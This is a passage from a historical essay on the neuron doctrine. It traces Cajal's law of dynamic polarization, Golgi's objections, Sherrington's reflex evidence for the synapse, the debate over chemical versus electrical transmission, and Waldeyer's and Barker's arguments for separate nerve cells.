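The revised rule also covered cells outside the sensory ganglia. According to *Diversity of Axonal and Dendritic Contributions to Neuronal Output*, the original law could fit only cells whose axon arises directly from the cell body. Cajal and his brother Pedro Ramón had found "shepherd's crook" cells in the optic lobe of birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. The axon of these cells begins on a dendrite, far from the cell body. Many invertebrate nerve cells have a similar form, with the cell body set to one side on a stalk.

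Later recordings support Cajal here too. In the motor cells that drive a locust's wings, impulses in the axon reach about 100 millivolts, while the cell body shows only a passive signal of about 10 millivolts. Axons that arise from dendrites are also more common in mammals than Cajal could have known. Triarhou reports a study of mice and rats in which the axon arose from a dendrite in half the pyramidal cells of one region of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

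Golgi remarked in 1906 that Cajal had repeatedly modified his theory to fit awkward facts. This is true, but the 1897 change also committed Cajal to a new claim, that impulses can bypass the cell body, which could have turned out to be false.

Cajal's next change, in 1899, made the law harder to refute. He added that impulses take the shortest path from where they enter the cell to where the axon begins. Barberis reads this as a design principle that explains a cell's shape. Cajal held that nerve cells save conduction time, cell material and space, and he used these savings to explain why an axon might start from a dendrite. But an arrangement that wastes one of the three could still be said to save another, so almost any shape could be made to fit.

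### Cells without an axon

Neither version of the law gives a direction for a cell that has no axon. The best-known examples are the amacrine cells of the retina, which older texts call spongioblasts. In his Nobel lecture, Cajal described how fibres from the brain act on amacrine cells in birds through an intermediate cell that has an axon. The amacrine cells then pass the impulse to the junctions between bipolar and ganglion cells. Some of their branches must therefore deliver impulses without being axons, and he offered no rule for telling which ones. In the same lecture he said that in twenty-five years he had never met a fact contrary to his propositions, which included the law.

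Physiologists have since found many more exceptions. In many nerve cells, impulses also travel backwards from the axon and cell body into the dendrites, and some dendrites release signalling chemicals as well as receiving them. The law still describes the usual direction of conduction.

### Did dendrites feed the cell?

Golgi had a more basic reason to doubt the law. He thought dendrites were chiefly organs of nutrition because so many of them ended on blood vessels. If they did not carry impulses, they had no direction of conduction. In the cerebellum of young birds, he had traced some dendrites past the brain's surface to blood vessels in its membranes, and he asked how such branches could serve only to receive impulses.

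He also cited the giant nerve cells of the anglerfish, which mostly lack dendrites and have blood vessels that push into the cell body, as if in place of dendrites. In the Purkinje cells of a patient who had died with chorea, a disorder of involuntary movement, Golgi found calcium deposits more often in the finest dendrites than in the cell bodies or axons. Achille Monti blocked small vessels in the brains of animals and, using Golgi's stain, found that damage began at the tips of the dendrites, and only in dendrites that pointed towards the blocked vessel.

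Monti's result is good evidence that dendrites depend on nearby blood vessels, but much weaker evidence that they feed the rest of the cell. The part of a cell nearest a failed blood supply might be damaged first whatever its function. Golgi never treated nutrition as the dendrites' only role.

The Hungarian neurologist Károly Schaffer went further in 1897 and argued that only axons and their side branches conduct, with the side branches receiving impulses and the main axon sending them out. Cajal had two strong replies. The ganglion cells of the retina and the granule cells of the cerebellum have no side branches on their axons, so on Schaffer's account they would have nowhere to receive an impulse. Mitral cells send dendrites into the olfactory glomeruli even in fish, amphibians and reptiles, where the glomeruli contain few capillaries or none, which counted against the idea that those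 dendrites were there to collect food.

This makes a purely nutritive role for dendrites very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out that they take up nutrients. It is also evidence against Golgi's network being the only path between cells. If impulses reached a cell only through axon branches, a retinal ganglion cell could not pass on what the bipolar cells had received, because it has no such branches near its cell body.

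### How far the law supports separate cells

Golgi called the law inessential to the neuron theory, and in 1906 he also held that it "escapes" direct physiological analysis and was only one interpretation of nerve function among others. He was largely right that it couldn't be tested directly, since no one could yet record from a single dendrite in the brain. But Bethe's experiments on crabs had shown that parts of the law could be tested. Berlucchi (2007), in *Riflessioni sull'incontro mancato della neuroistologia di Golgi e Cajal con la neurofisiologia*, argues that Golgi and Cajal both neglected physiologists' findings.

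The law adds little evidence for contact over fusion, because the direction of travel is just as likely under either. If the fibres from the nose fused with the dendrites of the mitral cells, an odour would still start an impulse in the nose, the impulse would still enter the mitral cell through its dendrite, and Cajal would have drawn the same arrows. The law is also not independent evidence, because Cajal derived it from the same stained cells that he had used to argue for free endings. In his Nobel lecture he called it an "induction from numerous morphological facts".

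The law was more valuable for turning a drawing into a claim about function. An anatomist who knew where the axons and dendrites lay could propose a route for an impulse, and a physiologist could test it. In 1934, Cajal's pupil Rafael Lorente de Nó mapped circuits in the hippocampus. He wrote that the arrows in his diagram followed Cajal's law, and that the diagram would need a quite different interpretation if impulses could cross the junctions in both directions.

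The English physiologist Charles Sherrington had already shown that axons within the central nervous system of mammals can conduct impulses towards their cell bodies as well as away from them. Cajal replied that this contradicted only van Gehuchten's stricter version of the law, in which backward conduction was impossible, since his own described the normal direction. This reply preserved the law but gave up its explanation, because if an axon can conduct both ways, its structure cannot be what makes impulses normally travel in one direction. The cause has to lie somewhere else, perhaps where one cell meets the next.

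## Sherrington's synapse inferred from reflexes

Sherrington attributed the one-way travel of impulses to the junction between one nerve cell and the next. He had never seen such a junction, and he described it by its effects on the impulses that crossed it.

### A name for the junction

In the 1890s Sherrington was revising the part on the nervous system for a new edition of a textbook by Michael Foster, his former teacher at Cambridge. Sherrington (1937) recalled in a letter to the physiologist John Fulton that he had wanted to call the junction a "syndesm", from the Greek for a bond. According to *The synapse*, which quotes the letter, Foster consulted the classicist Arthur Verrall, who proposed "synapse" (from a Greek verb for touching or clasping together) because it made a better adjective.

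Foster and Sherrington introduced the term "synapse" cautiously in *A text book of physiology* (1897). "So far as our present knowledge goes", they wrote, the tip of an axon's branch is "merely in contact with" the next cell. They added that the impulse could change its nature as it crossed this break. Edward Schäfer, who had traced the nerves of jellyfish twenty years earlier, thought "junction" was adequate. Sherrington objected that it suggested a passive union, whereas he wanted a word for something active, like one wrestler catching hold of another.

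The idea of contact came from anatomy. De Carlos and Molnar credit Sherrington with influencing the Royal Society to invite Cajal to lecture in London in 1894, and Cajal stayed with Sherrington during the visit. Sherrington's measurements of reflexes were new evidence, but he interpreted them with Cajal's free endings already in mind.

### How a reflex differs from a nerve

A reflex arc runs from a sense organ along a sensory nerve into the spinal cord, then out along a motor nerve to a muscle. Most of its length is ordinary nerve. If the part inside the cord were also ordinary nerve, the whole arc should behave like one long nerve ending at a muscle.

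In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, Sherrington (1906) listed eleven ways in which conduction through a reflex arc differs from conduction along a nerve trunk. He worked mainly on dogs whose spinal cord he had cut across, so that the brain could not affect the reflexes. He studied the flexion reflex, which pulls the leg up when something hurts the foot, and the scratch reflex, in which the hind leg scratches at a tickled shoulder or flank. The table shows the main contrasts, with figures in milliseconds (ms) from his own experiments and those of other physiologists.

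| Property | Nerve trunk | Reflex arc |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None measurable at the point of stimulation, then about 3 cm of travel per ms | A further delay, which is longer for weak stimuli |
| After-discharge | The muscle usually relaxes within 150 ms of the last shock | The same muscles often stay contracted for 5 seconds |
| Summation | Weak shocks hardly ever add up | In one series, scratching began only at the 44th shock |
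| Direction | Both ways | From the sensory side to the motor side only |
| Rhythm | One response per shock, even at 500 shocks a second | About four scratches a second, almost regardless of the rate of the shocks |
| Fatigue | Very little | The response weakens and may stop |
| Lack of oxygen | A frog's nerve works for 3 to 5 hours in nitrogen | A frog's reflexes fail in about 45 minutes |
| Drugs | Strychnine has no appreciable effect | Strychnine alters reflexes enormously |

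The contrast in direction is the strongest evidence against a simple network. When an experimenter cuts a sensory root and stimulates the end still attached to the cord, muscles contract. Charles Bell, François Magendie and their followers had established that the same stimulus to a cut motor root produces no movement or sign of sensation. Since both kinds of fibre can conduct in both directions, the impulse must travel up the motor fibre into the cord and stop somewhere inside it.

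This was hard to reconcile with Golgi's view that side branches of motor axons ran into his network. If they did, an impulse sent backwards up one motor fibre should have spread through those branches and come out along others. Sherrington saw the same difficulty for any theory that joined the motor cells directly to each other. Golgi's supporters would have had to assume that some part of the network conducted in only one direction.

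The impulse could still have had an effect even though the other motor roots were silent. Birdsey Renshaw described a recurrent inhibitory pathway in the spinal cord in 1940 (Clarac, 2005, *The History of Reflexes Part 2*). Impulses that run back along the side branches of motor axons can inhibit motor cells through this pathway, and an observer watching for contractions would miss that inhibition.

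Fatigue also suggested a site inside the spinal cord. After Sherrington tired out the scratch reflex by stimulating one spot of skin, he could still evoke it from a spot two centimetres away, so the muscles and their motor cells could still work. He thought the fatigue probably arose at the first synapse on the sensory side, though he acknowledged that the nerve endings in the skin might have tired instead.

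### Subtracting the travel time

Sherrington's figures for the flexion reflex allow an estimate of the delay in the spinal cord. He took the whole path through a dog's leg and cord to be about two-thirds of a metre long and used the conduction speed of frog nerve, about 3 cm per ms. He allowed another 5 ms for the muscle to begin to shorten.

- Travel along the nerves: 66.7 cm ÷ 3 cm per ms ≈ 22 ms
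- Start of the contraction: 5 ms
- Expected total: 27 ms

With mild stimuli, the reflex usually took between 60 and 120 ms. Subtracting 27 ms leaves a delay of 33 to 93 ms that ordinary conduction does not explain.

The exact remainder is unreliable. With strong stimuli, Sherrington once recorded a total of only 22 ms, which would make the delay in the cord minus 5 ms. He must have overestimated the travel time, most likely because nerves conduct faster in a dog than in a frog. He knew that Hermann von Helmholtz had found a higher speed in warm-blooded animals. A higher speed would make the unexplained delay with mild stimuli even longer.

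Sherrington put more weight on comparisons that do not depend on how fast nerves conduct. Weak and strong stimuli to the same foot send impulses along the same nerves, and he knew of no good evidence that impulses from weak stimuli travel appreciably slower. Yet the reflex could take 120 ms after a weak stimulus and 22 ms after a strong one. The scratch reflex usually took 140 to 500 ms, and once more than 3.5 seconds, although it reaches the leg through the same motor nerves as the flexion reflex. The Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner had already shown that the delay arises wherever impulses pass through grey matter.

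One possible explanation for the delay was that the cells needed time to connect. Several anatomists, including Cajal, had suggested that nerve cells might move their processes to make or break contact. Sherrington tested this by starting a flexion reflex with a moderate stimulus and then suddenly strengthening it. If making the connection caused most of the delay, the muscle should have responded much sooner to the increase than to the first stimulus. In 30 trials, the muscle took an average of 48 ms to respond to the first stimulus and 38 ms to respond to the increase. It responded faster than in either case when the stimulus was at full strength from the start, although no connection was yet in use.

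Sherrington concluded that the delay came from the crossing itself. He later acknowledged that the stronger stimulus might have complicated the result by activating previously idle motor cells, for which the connection would have been new.

### From grey matter to a surface

Sherrington still had to explain why the delay should lie at the junctions and not elsewhere in the grey matter. He went through the other candidates:

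- **Supporting tissue.** White matter contains it too, and white matter does not show these peculiarities.
- **Cell bodies.** Bethe's crabs had kept their reflexes for a time without the motor cell bodies. Nicotine, which blocks impulses in the ganglia where one nerve cell passes them to another, had little effect on the ganglia of the spinal roots, where impulses pass cell bodies but do not change cells. Two sets of experiments had found no delay in the root ganglia, though two others disagreed.
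- **Fine branches.** Many are continuous with ordinary nerve fibres, so Sherrington thought it hard to justify supposing that they conduct very differently.

The last step is the weakest, because very thin branches might conduct more slowly than thick fibres. Sherrington acknowledged this possibility a few pages later.

Sherrington had better evidence from muscle. Physiologists generally agreed that a surface separates a motor nerve from the muscle it drives, and there is no nerve cell body there. Yet conduction across that surface shows several of the same peculiarities as a reflex, usually in a milder form. The comparison linked these peculiarities to a boundary that most physiologists already accepted.

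Sherrington then supposed, but only conditionally, that a similar boundary lies between nerve cells: "if there be not actual confluence, there must be a surface of separation". Such a surface would act as a membrane that could hold back charged particles, build up a voltage difference, or let some substances through more easily in one direction than the other.

A membrane of this kind would account for much of the list. If it let the relevant particles through in only one direction, impulses could cross only that way. If one impulse produced too small a change on the far side to start a new impulse, several would have to add up, which would take time. If that change outlasted the stimulus, the next cell might go on firing. The next cell would generate its own impulses, so their rhythm could differ from that of the incoming ones. Oxygen and drugs could alter the membrane without affecting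 the fibres on either side.

The argument shows what a boundary between neurons could do if it exists. Sherrington relied on other evidence that it exists in vertebrates: microscopists' reports of separate cells, and Wallerian degeneration, which he thought clearly stopped between one neuron and the next. He also accepted that many invertebrate nerve cells appeared to be continuous, as Apáthy and Bethe had reported.

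### Could a continuous network behave like this?

Sherrington used the jellyfish to test the link between one-way conduction and boundaries between nerve cells. George Romanes had cut the bell of a jellyfish into a long spiral strip and found that a contraction spread along it from either end. Bethe reported that neurofibrils ran unbroken from cell to cell in the jellyfish's nerve net. In vertebrates, where the fibrils seemed to stop at the edge of each cell, conduction through the spinal cord went only one way. Conduction therefore seemed to be two-way where nerve cells were continuous and one-way where they were separate.

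This comparison depended on Bethe's account of the jellyfish, which conflicted with Schäfer's. If Schäfer was right that the fibres are separate, then cells that only touch can pass impulses in both directions, and the jellyfish no longer supports the link.

Bethe's account also created a problem for Sherrington. After each beat, the jellyfish's bell responds less readily for a short time. This refractory phase was one of the features Sherrington had listed as far more marked in reflexes than in nerves. If the jellyfish's nerve net was continuous, at least one of those features could occur without any boundary between cells.

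The heart raised the same doubt. Sherrington repeatedly compared the scratch reflex to the heartbeat, because both keep their own rhythm and have a marked refractory phase. Many anatomists of the time thought heart muscle was a continuous mass of fused cells, yet the beat pauses between the upper and lower chambers. A physiologist in 1906 could reasonably conclude that a special region inside continuous tissue can delay an impulse. Electron microscopists later found boundaries between heart cells too, but Sherrington did not have that evidence.

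A short stretch of altered substance within a shared fibre could in principle also restrict impulses to one direction. Sherrington compared the one-way membrane he had in mind to the wall of the intestine, which takes up salt in one direction. That wall is a sheet of tissue, and the comparison does not require the membrane to lie exactly where one nerve cell ends and another begins.

*Minding the gap* reports that the American physiologist Joseph Erlanger later likened the synapse to an inactive stretch of a single nerve fibre, which an impulse can still get past. Lorente de Nó also explained synaptic transmission by analogy with such a stretch. Both men accepted that nerve cells were separate. But if a stretch of one continuous fibre can serve as a model of the synapse, the behaviour of impulses at the synapse cannot by itself prove that two cells meet there.

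The reflexes ruled out a network that conducts equally well everywhere and in every direction. Defenders of continuity therefore had to assume special regions where Cajal had placed the ends of cells. Contact between separate cells was a simpler explanation, because the boundary would itself be the special region. The advantage was modest, since nobody knew how a boundary would produce these effects either.

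### How long one crossing takes

The knee jerk, the kick that follows a tap below the kneecap, did not seem to fit this account. Sherrington gave its delay as about 10 ms, compared with 45 ms for the fastest blink Exner had recorded and 17 ms for the fastest spinal reflex Charles-Émile François-Franck had found. Many physiologists therefore thought it too quick to be a reflex and took it for a direct response of the stretched muscle. Sherrington knew that it disappeared when he cut the muscle's sensory nerves, but he left open whether it was a reflex. Human knee jerks are slower but still quick, averaging 19.7 ms from the tap to the muscle's electrical response in Travis's *Rate of Reflex Conduction in a Cataleptic Patient*.

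The knee jerk turned out to be a true reflex with a very short path through the spinal cord. In the 1920s Sherrington and Edward Liddell showed that a muscle contracts reflexively when stretched. Clarac describes how David Lloyd, in 1943, stimulated a sensory root, recorded the electrical response in the matching motor root, and showed from the timing that this reflex crosses only one synapse.

The delay of the knee jerk sets a rough upper limit on the time a signal needs to cross one synapse. If the reflex takes 10 ms and the muscle needs 5 ms to begin contracting, only 5 ms remain for the signal to travel to the spinal cord, cross the synapse and travel back. In later recordings, the crossing itself took less than a millisecond.

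Most of the 33 to 93 ms left over from the flexion reflex therefore cannot be the delay at a single junction. The impulses must have crossed several junctions or waited for others to add to their effect. William Stirling had already traced long reflex delays to this kind of summation in the 1870s. The later measurements confirmed that something different happens at the junction and showed how quickly it happens. They did not show whether the two cells were fused there, since a special region in a continuous fibre could also delay an impulse by less than a millisecond.

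### Loewi's two hearts

Physiologists could have decided more easily between contact and continuity if they had known what carried the signal across. At Cambridge, John Langley painted nicotine onto the ganglia of nerves that control the internal organs. The drug stopped impulses in fibres that ended in a ganglion but not in those that only passed through it. The junction was therefore chemically different from the fibre. In 1904 Langley's student Thomas Elliott suggested that certain nerves might release adrenaline when an impulse reaches their ends. Few physiologists took up the idea.

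In 1921 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi slowed a frog's heart by stimulating its vagus nerve. He transferred fluid from that heart to a second one, which slowed too. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* points out that Walter Dixon had done a similar experiment in 1907. Dixon stimulated the vagus of one heart, and an extract from that heart slowed another. The drug atropine blocked the effect.

Loewi and others had trouble repeating his result. The frog's vagus contains both fibres that speed up the heart and fibres that slow it, and the slowing fibres have a significant effect only in winter, when Loewi did the experiment. The cold laboratory also slowed the breakdown of the active substance, later identified as acetylcholine, so enough of it survived the transfer.

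No nerve joined the two hearts, so a nerve's effect could evidently pass from one place to another without continuous living tissue between them. This removed an old reason for believing in a network, that an impulse seemed to need an unbroken path. Chemical transmission also naturally explained one-way conduction, since one side releases the substance and the other responds to it.

But Loewi's experiment concerned a nerve acting on muscle, where physiologists already accepted a boundary. It also measured a slow effect on the heartbeat, whereas reflexes take a fraction of a second. A supporter of the network theory could accept the result and still hold that nerve cells in the brain were continuous.

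### Electrical or chemical

In the 1930s the English physiologist Henry Dale and his colleagues found strong evidence that acetylcholine also carries signals between nerve cells in ganglia and from motor nerves to skeletal muscles. Many physiologists resisted, above all the Australian John Eccles, who had worked with Sherrington at Oxford. Eccles accepted that a chemical might produce slow effects, but argued that transmission within a few milliseconds must be electrical.

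He also tested acetylcholine, along with a drug that prevents its breakdown, on the isolated spinal cord of a frog and found no sign that it carried impulses there. According to *Circuits and Synapses*, he took this as evidence against any chemical transmission in the cord. But the result counted only against acetylcholine, and the drugs then available could test for few other substances.

Both sides in the dispute over whether transmission was electrical or chemical believed that nerve cells were separate. *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* dates the question to the 1870s, before the neuron doctrine, when most anatomists still believed in a continuous network. Electrical transmission gave no reason to prefer either separate or fused cells, because current could pass through a fused junction at least as easily as across a gap. Chemical transmission, however, would not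 have required the cells to be fused.

By 1951 Eccles had accepted that acetylcholine carries the signal from nerve to muscle. That year, with Lawrence Brock and John Coombs in New Zealand, he reported using very fine glass tubes to record from inside single motor cells in the spinal cord of a cat. A resting nerve cell is electrically negative inside. Signals that excited the cell made it less negative, as expected under both the electrical and chemical theories, but signals that inhibited it made it more negative. Eccles could explain this only by the release of a chemical, and he gave up the electrical theory of synapses on these cells at once.

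Todman (2009), in *Synapse*, includes Loewi's and Dale's work among the discoveries that firmly established the neuron doctrine. Their work seems to have played a smaller role, because most physiologists had accepted that neurons were separate cells decades before they accepted chemical transmission.

Eccles's recordings still test continuity more directly than any of the evidence Sherrington listed. If the arriving fibre were continuous with the motor cell, the voltage of an impulse should have spread straight into the cell and made its interior less negative. A change to a more negative voltage is hard to explain without a separate process on the motor cell's side of a boundary. But the evidence came from one kind of cell in the cat, only a few years before electron microscopists saw the gap itself.

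## Waldeyer's review of 1891 and the argument from agreement

Most anatomists had accepted that nerve cells are separate before Sherrington published his reflex measurements or Loewi did his heart experiments. Their evidence came mainly from stained tissue, embryos and injured nerves. In 1891 the Berlin anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer combined these findings into one theory and named its unit the neuron.

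### A review of other people's work

Waldeyer lectured to the Berlin Medical Society, and a Berlin weekly printed his account in July 1891. He published a fuller review in another medical weekly, the *Deutsche medizinische Wochenschrift*. Garrison and colleagues list five instalments, totalling only 19 pages. According to *Etymology and the neuron(e)* (Mehta, Mehta and colleagues, 2019), the English anatomist Alexander Hill published a translation in *Brain* the same year.

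Waldeyer reported no new observations on whether nerve cells join. He had also relied on other researchers' work in 1888, when he reviewed more than 200 publications on cell division and coined the word "chromosome". Scheuerlein, Henschke and Köckerling (2017), in *Wilhelm von Waldeyer-Hartz*, point out that he had never done experiments on chromosomes. They consider his summaries, which were often clearer than the original papers, his main scientific merit.

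The research behind the 1891 theory was of several kinds:

- **Embryos:** His's descriptions of separate neuroblasts.
- **Injury:** Forel's experiments on cut nerves.
- **Stained vertebrate tissue:** work by Cajal, Kölliker, Retzius, van Gehuchten and Lenhossék, mostly with the Golgi stain.
- **Invertebrates:** studies of crustaceans and worms by Nansen, Retzius and Wilhelm Biedermann.

The evidence in Waldeyer's review was less varied than the number of researchers it names suggests. DeFelipe describes studies with the Golgi method as the core of the review.

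Cajal is said to have complained that Waldeyer had merely summarised Cajal's research in a daily paper and invented a word. This was unfair, because the case for discrete neurons also rested on evidence from embryos and injured nerves, and Cajal was not the first to study either.

### How firmly Waldeyer rejected the network

Waldeyer listed four parts of a neuron: a nerve cell, its nerve process (the axon), the side branches of that process, and the branching at its end. In Hill's translation, he added that this holds "if we do not allow the existence of a reticular connection". The German original contains the same condition. The definition assumes that there is no network, so it is not evidence against one.

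Waldeyer was firmer in the last instalment of the fuller review. He wrote that the axons of all nerve fibres "have been proved to proceed directly from the cells" and that a connection with a fibre network, or an origin from one, "does not take place" (translation reproduced in Today in Science History's *Wilhelm von Waldeyer Quotes*).

Some later writers call Waldeyer neutral on whether nerve cells meet by contact. The condition in his definition partly supports them, but his flat denial of a connection is not neutral. He seems to have rejected the network while recognising that his definition depended on rejecting it, but neither passage describes what happens where two cells meet.

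Waldeyer's claim of proof was premature even for the origin of axons. The chain theory still had supporters, and Harrison did not report fibres growing from living nerve tissue until 1907.

Waldeyer's view of conduction also differed from dynamic polarization, the rule that textbooks later attached to his theory. In a passage that Golgi quoted in his Nobel lecture, Waldeyer wrote that a neuron can conduct equally well from its body to its terminal branches or in the opposite direction. He thought that motor impulses travel only away from the cell body, but that sensory impulses can travel either way. This view fits the sensory ganglion cell without classing its outer branch as a dendrite, which dynamic polarization requires.

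### Why anatomists needed a new word

In 1891 the latest edition of *Quain's Anatomy*, a standard textbook, still divided nervous tissue into two structural elements, fibres and cells. The American anatomist Frank Baker quoted this passage in *Recent Discoveries in the Nervous System* (1893) to show how recently opinion had changed. "Nerve cell" usually meant only the cell body and the stumps of its processes. Barker called this the "torso" of the cell in *Progress of Neurology*, an address he gave in December 1898. He argued that anatomists could not properly apply cell theory to nervous tissue until they recognised the long processes as parts of cells.

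Waldeyer used "nerve cell" in the old sense, for the cell body alone. His new word, "neuron", let anatomists refer to the cell body and its fibres together without confusion.

The word "neuron" was not entirely new. In classical Greek it meant a sinew, tendon or cord. Benjamin Lowne had used it in 1883 for part of an insect's or crustacean's eye, and Burt Wilder in 1884 for the whole brain and spinal cord. In 1893 Edward Schäfer proposed keeping "neuron" for the axon alone and calling the whole unit a nerve cell, since biologists called every other cell a cell. Gowers objected in 1899 that people would inevitably go on calling the cell body the cell, so if the whole unit were also called a cell, the cell body would have no name of its own. He thought it was futile to keep resisting Waldeyer's usage.

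The word "neuron" came into wide use before there was agreement on its meaning. Waldeyer did not list dendrites among the neuron's four parts, although he may have counted them as part of the nerve cell. In 1900 Mott credited him with a definition that explicitly included them. Golgi complained in 1906 that many authors were using "neuron" as another word for "nerve cell". He had little objection to that meaning, because he agreed that a cell and its fibre were continuous, but he objected to Waldeyer's definition of the neuron as independent.

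### Agreement as an argument

Two years after Waldeyer's review, Baker presented the new theory to the Biological Society of Washington as the result of several methods. He said the first clear insight into the subject had come from His's work on embryos. Waller had cut nerve fibres and used the degeneration that followed to show which fibres depended on which cells. Paul Flechsig had separated bundles in the white matter by the age at which their fibres acquired myelin, and Baker wrote that this supplemented and checked the results from degeneration. The Golgi stain then showed the final branches.

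Baker's account of the sensory roots shows how these methods could complement one another. Degeneration and the timing of myelin formation had helped anatomists work out where bundles of sensory fibres ran in the spinal cord. Cajal's stained preparations showed that most of the fibres fork on entering the cord, one branch running up and the other down. The indirect methods were better at locating bundles than at revealing the shape of a single fibre.

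Baker's argument was weaker where he moved from the embryo to the adult. The growth cone has slight bumps that he took for the beginnings of the final branches. He concluded that the independence of young nerve cells "is preserved in the adult tissue". Golgi later attacked this step.

In a passage quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*, Cajal called the theory the doctrine "of His and of Forel" and an "inevitable postulate" of the facts. The two men were an embryologist and an investigator of injured nerves, while Cajal's own evidence came from stained tissue. He was more cautious about physiology, where he said some inferences could not count as dogma.

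The German physiologist Max Verworn made the argument from agreement explicit in a lecture in 1900. According to Werner Rosenthal's *Der gegenwärtige Stand der Neuronlehre* ("The present state of the neuron doctrine", 1901), Verworn stressed that microscopic anatomy (with both silver and methylene blue stains), embryology, and the pathology of vertebrates had all led to the same doctrine. Rosenthal writes that the theory was accepted quickly because it followed naturally from the observations available in 1891.

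### Barker's four grounds

The physician Lewellys Barker gave a fuller list in the *American Journal of Insanity* in July 1898. In 1899, the column *Progress in Medicine*, in *The Hospital*, summarised his four grounds for the doctrine. The table relates them to the four earlier claims: that a fibre and its cell body are one cell (claim 1), and that this cell arises from one embryonic cell (claim 2), lives and dies as a unit (claim 3), and meets other cells by contact (claim 4).

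| Barker's ground | Main support | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Other tissues consist of cells, so nervous tissue probably does too | A starting presumption for claim 1 | Whether nerve cells, like some other cells, join |
| Nerve cells in the embryo are independent, and many migrate a considerable distance | Claim 2 | Whether they fuse later |
| Degeneration of a given kind stays within the injured unit | Claims 1 and 3 | Whether a join could carry impulses but not nourishment |
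| Some stains pick out single units and leave others only partly stained | Claim 1, and weakly claim 4 | Whether the stain can enter a very fine bridge |

The presumption from other tissues does not rest on any observation of nervous tissue. It was a reasonable starting point because cell theory had succeeded almost everywhere else, but it provides little evidence about whether nerve cells merely touch or are continuous. Barker himself told his audience in December 1898 that bridges of living substance directly unite some cells in the body. If such cells still counted as cells, nervous tissue could be both cellular and continuous.

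The migration of young nerve cells is better evidence. A cell that moves far from its starting point cannot easily be a fixed part of a continuous mass, at least while it is moving.

The argument from stains also needs care because, as Cajal knew, silver could stop partway along a single axon, at the edge of the myelin. Silver often blackened one cell and left its neighbours almost clear, which made the cell look like a natural unit. If two cells shared living substance, one might expect silver to pass from one into the other.

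All four grounds support the view that the nervous system is made of cells, but only the stains give even somewhat direct evidence about contact between adult cells. Most of the later support described in *Progress in Medicine* came from Marchi's and Nissl's stains, which strengthened the evidence from degeneration but did not test contact in a new way.

### Golgi's three claims

Golgi divided the doctrine differently in 1906. He listed what its supporters believed, whereas Barker had listed their reasons for believing it. According to Golgi, the doctrine held that:

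1. a neuron is an embryological unit, derived from a single embryonic cell;
2. a neuron is still one cell in the adult, including its dendrites and its axon;
3. a neuron is a physiological unit.

He listed several further propositions under the claim that the neuron is a physiological unit, including that neurons communicate only by contact, that there is hardly any nervous tissue apart from neurons, and that each neuron is a unit of nourishment. He therefore presented contact between cells, the central issue in his dispute with Cajal, as an addition to a claim about function.

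Golgi also changed the wording of the second claim. He first stated it as the claim that the adult neuron is one cell, which he mostly accepted. When he criticised it, he reworded it to say that the adult neuron is an *independent* cell unit, which he rejected. Evidence that a fibre belongs to a particular cell supports the first version but does not establish the second.

None of Barker's four grounds was an experiment on how a neuron conducts, yet Golgi could fairly describe the doctrine as including a physiological unit. Rosenthal noted that physiologists had scarcely taken part in formulating the theory, and that its physiological side consisted partly of necessary inferences from anatomy and partly of guesses. Golgi traced the functional claim to Waldeyer and said he had expressed it "with perfect precision". He pointed to a passage near the end of the review, where Waldeyer said that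 recent research made it possible to demarcate the anatomical and functional parts of the nervous system more precisely.

Golgi judged each claim by its own evidence, which he found inconclusive. He could therefore set aside degeneration when he discussed embryos, and embryos when he discussed stained adult tissue. Barker instead asked what all the findings had in common. Golgi was right that evidence for one claim does not automatically support another, but by judging each claim separately, he could not credit the neuron doctrine with explaining several unrelated findings at once.

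### One hypothesis under one name

Wilhelm His wanted to know where nerve fibres come from, Forel traced nerves to their cells of origin, and Cajal looked for the ends of axon branches. Because they had started with different questions, each could have been right about his own even if another had been wrong.

Waldeyer combined the results of the different methods into one theory, which required them to agree on the extent of the same unit. In a motor cell of the spinal cord, for example, the fibre that grows from the neuroblast should be the fibre that silver staining shows leaving the adult cell. If someone cuts that fibre, the part beyond the cut should die and the same cell body should react. The results of any one of these three methods could not be predicted from either of the others alone.

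Evidence from any of these fields could also have refuted the theory. When Bethe and others reported that the outer stump of a cut nerve could rebuild its own fibres, they challenged a doctrine supported mainly by the Golgi stain. To answer them, Cajal had to show where the new fibres came from, because more pictures of free endings in the cerebellum would not have settled the question.

The disadvantage of a single name was that people could accept "the neuron doctrine" and mean different things by it. Rosenthal's comparison of Verworn with the German psychiatrist Alfred Hoche shows this. Verworn considered only one claim essential, that a nerve cell and its fibre are one cell. Hoche also required that the unit remain separate, because its processes end freely, and that it work as a functional unit in which every part is indispensable to normal excitation.

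Verworn stressed the agreement among three fields but did not think it ruled out fusion. He even thought it most likely that many neurons in adult animals are directly continuous with one another. By his definition, the electron micrographs of the 1950s did not test the essential part of the doctrine, whereas by Hoche's they tested one of several requirements. Guillery's view is closer to Hoche's. He writes in *Early electron microscopic observations of synaptic structures in the cerebral cortex* that the electron microscope illuminated only the part of the doctrine concerned with discontinuity.

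The column *Progress in Medicine* counted Held's findings as confirmation of the neuron doctrine. Held had reported that nerve cells are separate when young but that their living substance fuses in the adult, although he could still tell the fused cells apart by the distribution of small particles inside them. His findings supported separate origins and recognisable cells, but they contradicted the claim that adult cells meet only by contact.

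## Observations that pointed the other way

Held was one of several investigators around 1900 whose results seemed to favour continuity. Most of them used newer stains than Golgi's, and for a while opinion appeared to be shifting. In December 1906 Golgi said in Stockholm that the neuron doctrine was "going out of favour". When Eduardo García Solá, the rector of the University of Granada, wrote of the "decadence" of the neuron, Cajal replied in July 1907 with a long article on the opposing evidence. Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou translated it into English in *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (2013).

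### Threads that run from cell to cell

The Hungarian zoologist István Apáthy studied earthworms and leeches at Naples. He stained the fine neurofibrils inside their nerve cells and reported that they passed from one cell into another. He also described a diffuse network of threads.

Apáthy and the physiologist Albrecht Bethe built a general theory on the neurofibrils, in which only the fibrils carry the impulse and the surrounding substance nourishes them. They thought each fibril ran through the cell as an insulated conductor, without branching or joining its neighbours. They therefore considered the fibril the true unit of the nervous system and the cell body merely a place where fibrils cross. If a fibril continued into the next cell, the boundary between the cells would not affect the impulse.

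According to *Progress in Medicine*, Barker considered many of Apáthy's findings old and thought that even if the rest were right, Waldeyer's doctrine would not have to be abandoned. He claimed only that the human nervous system consists largely of separate cells, which findings in leeches could hardly disprove.

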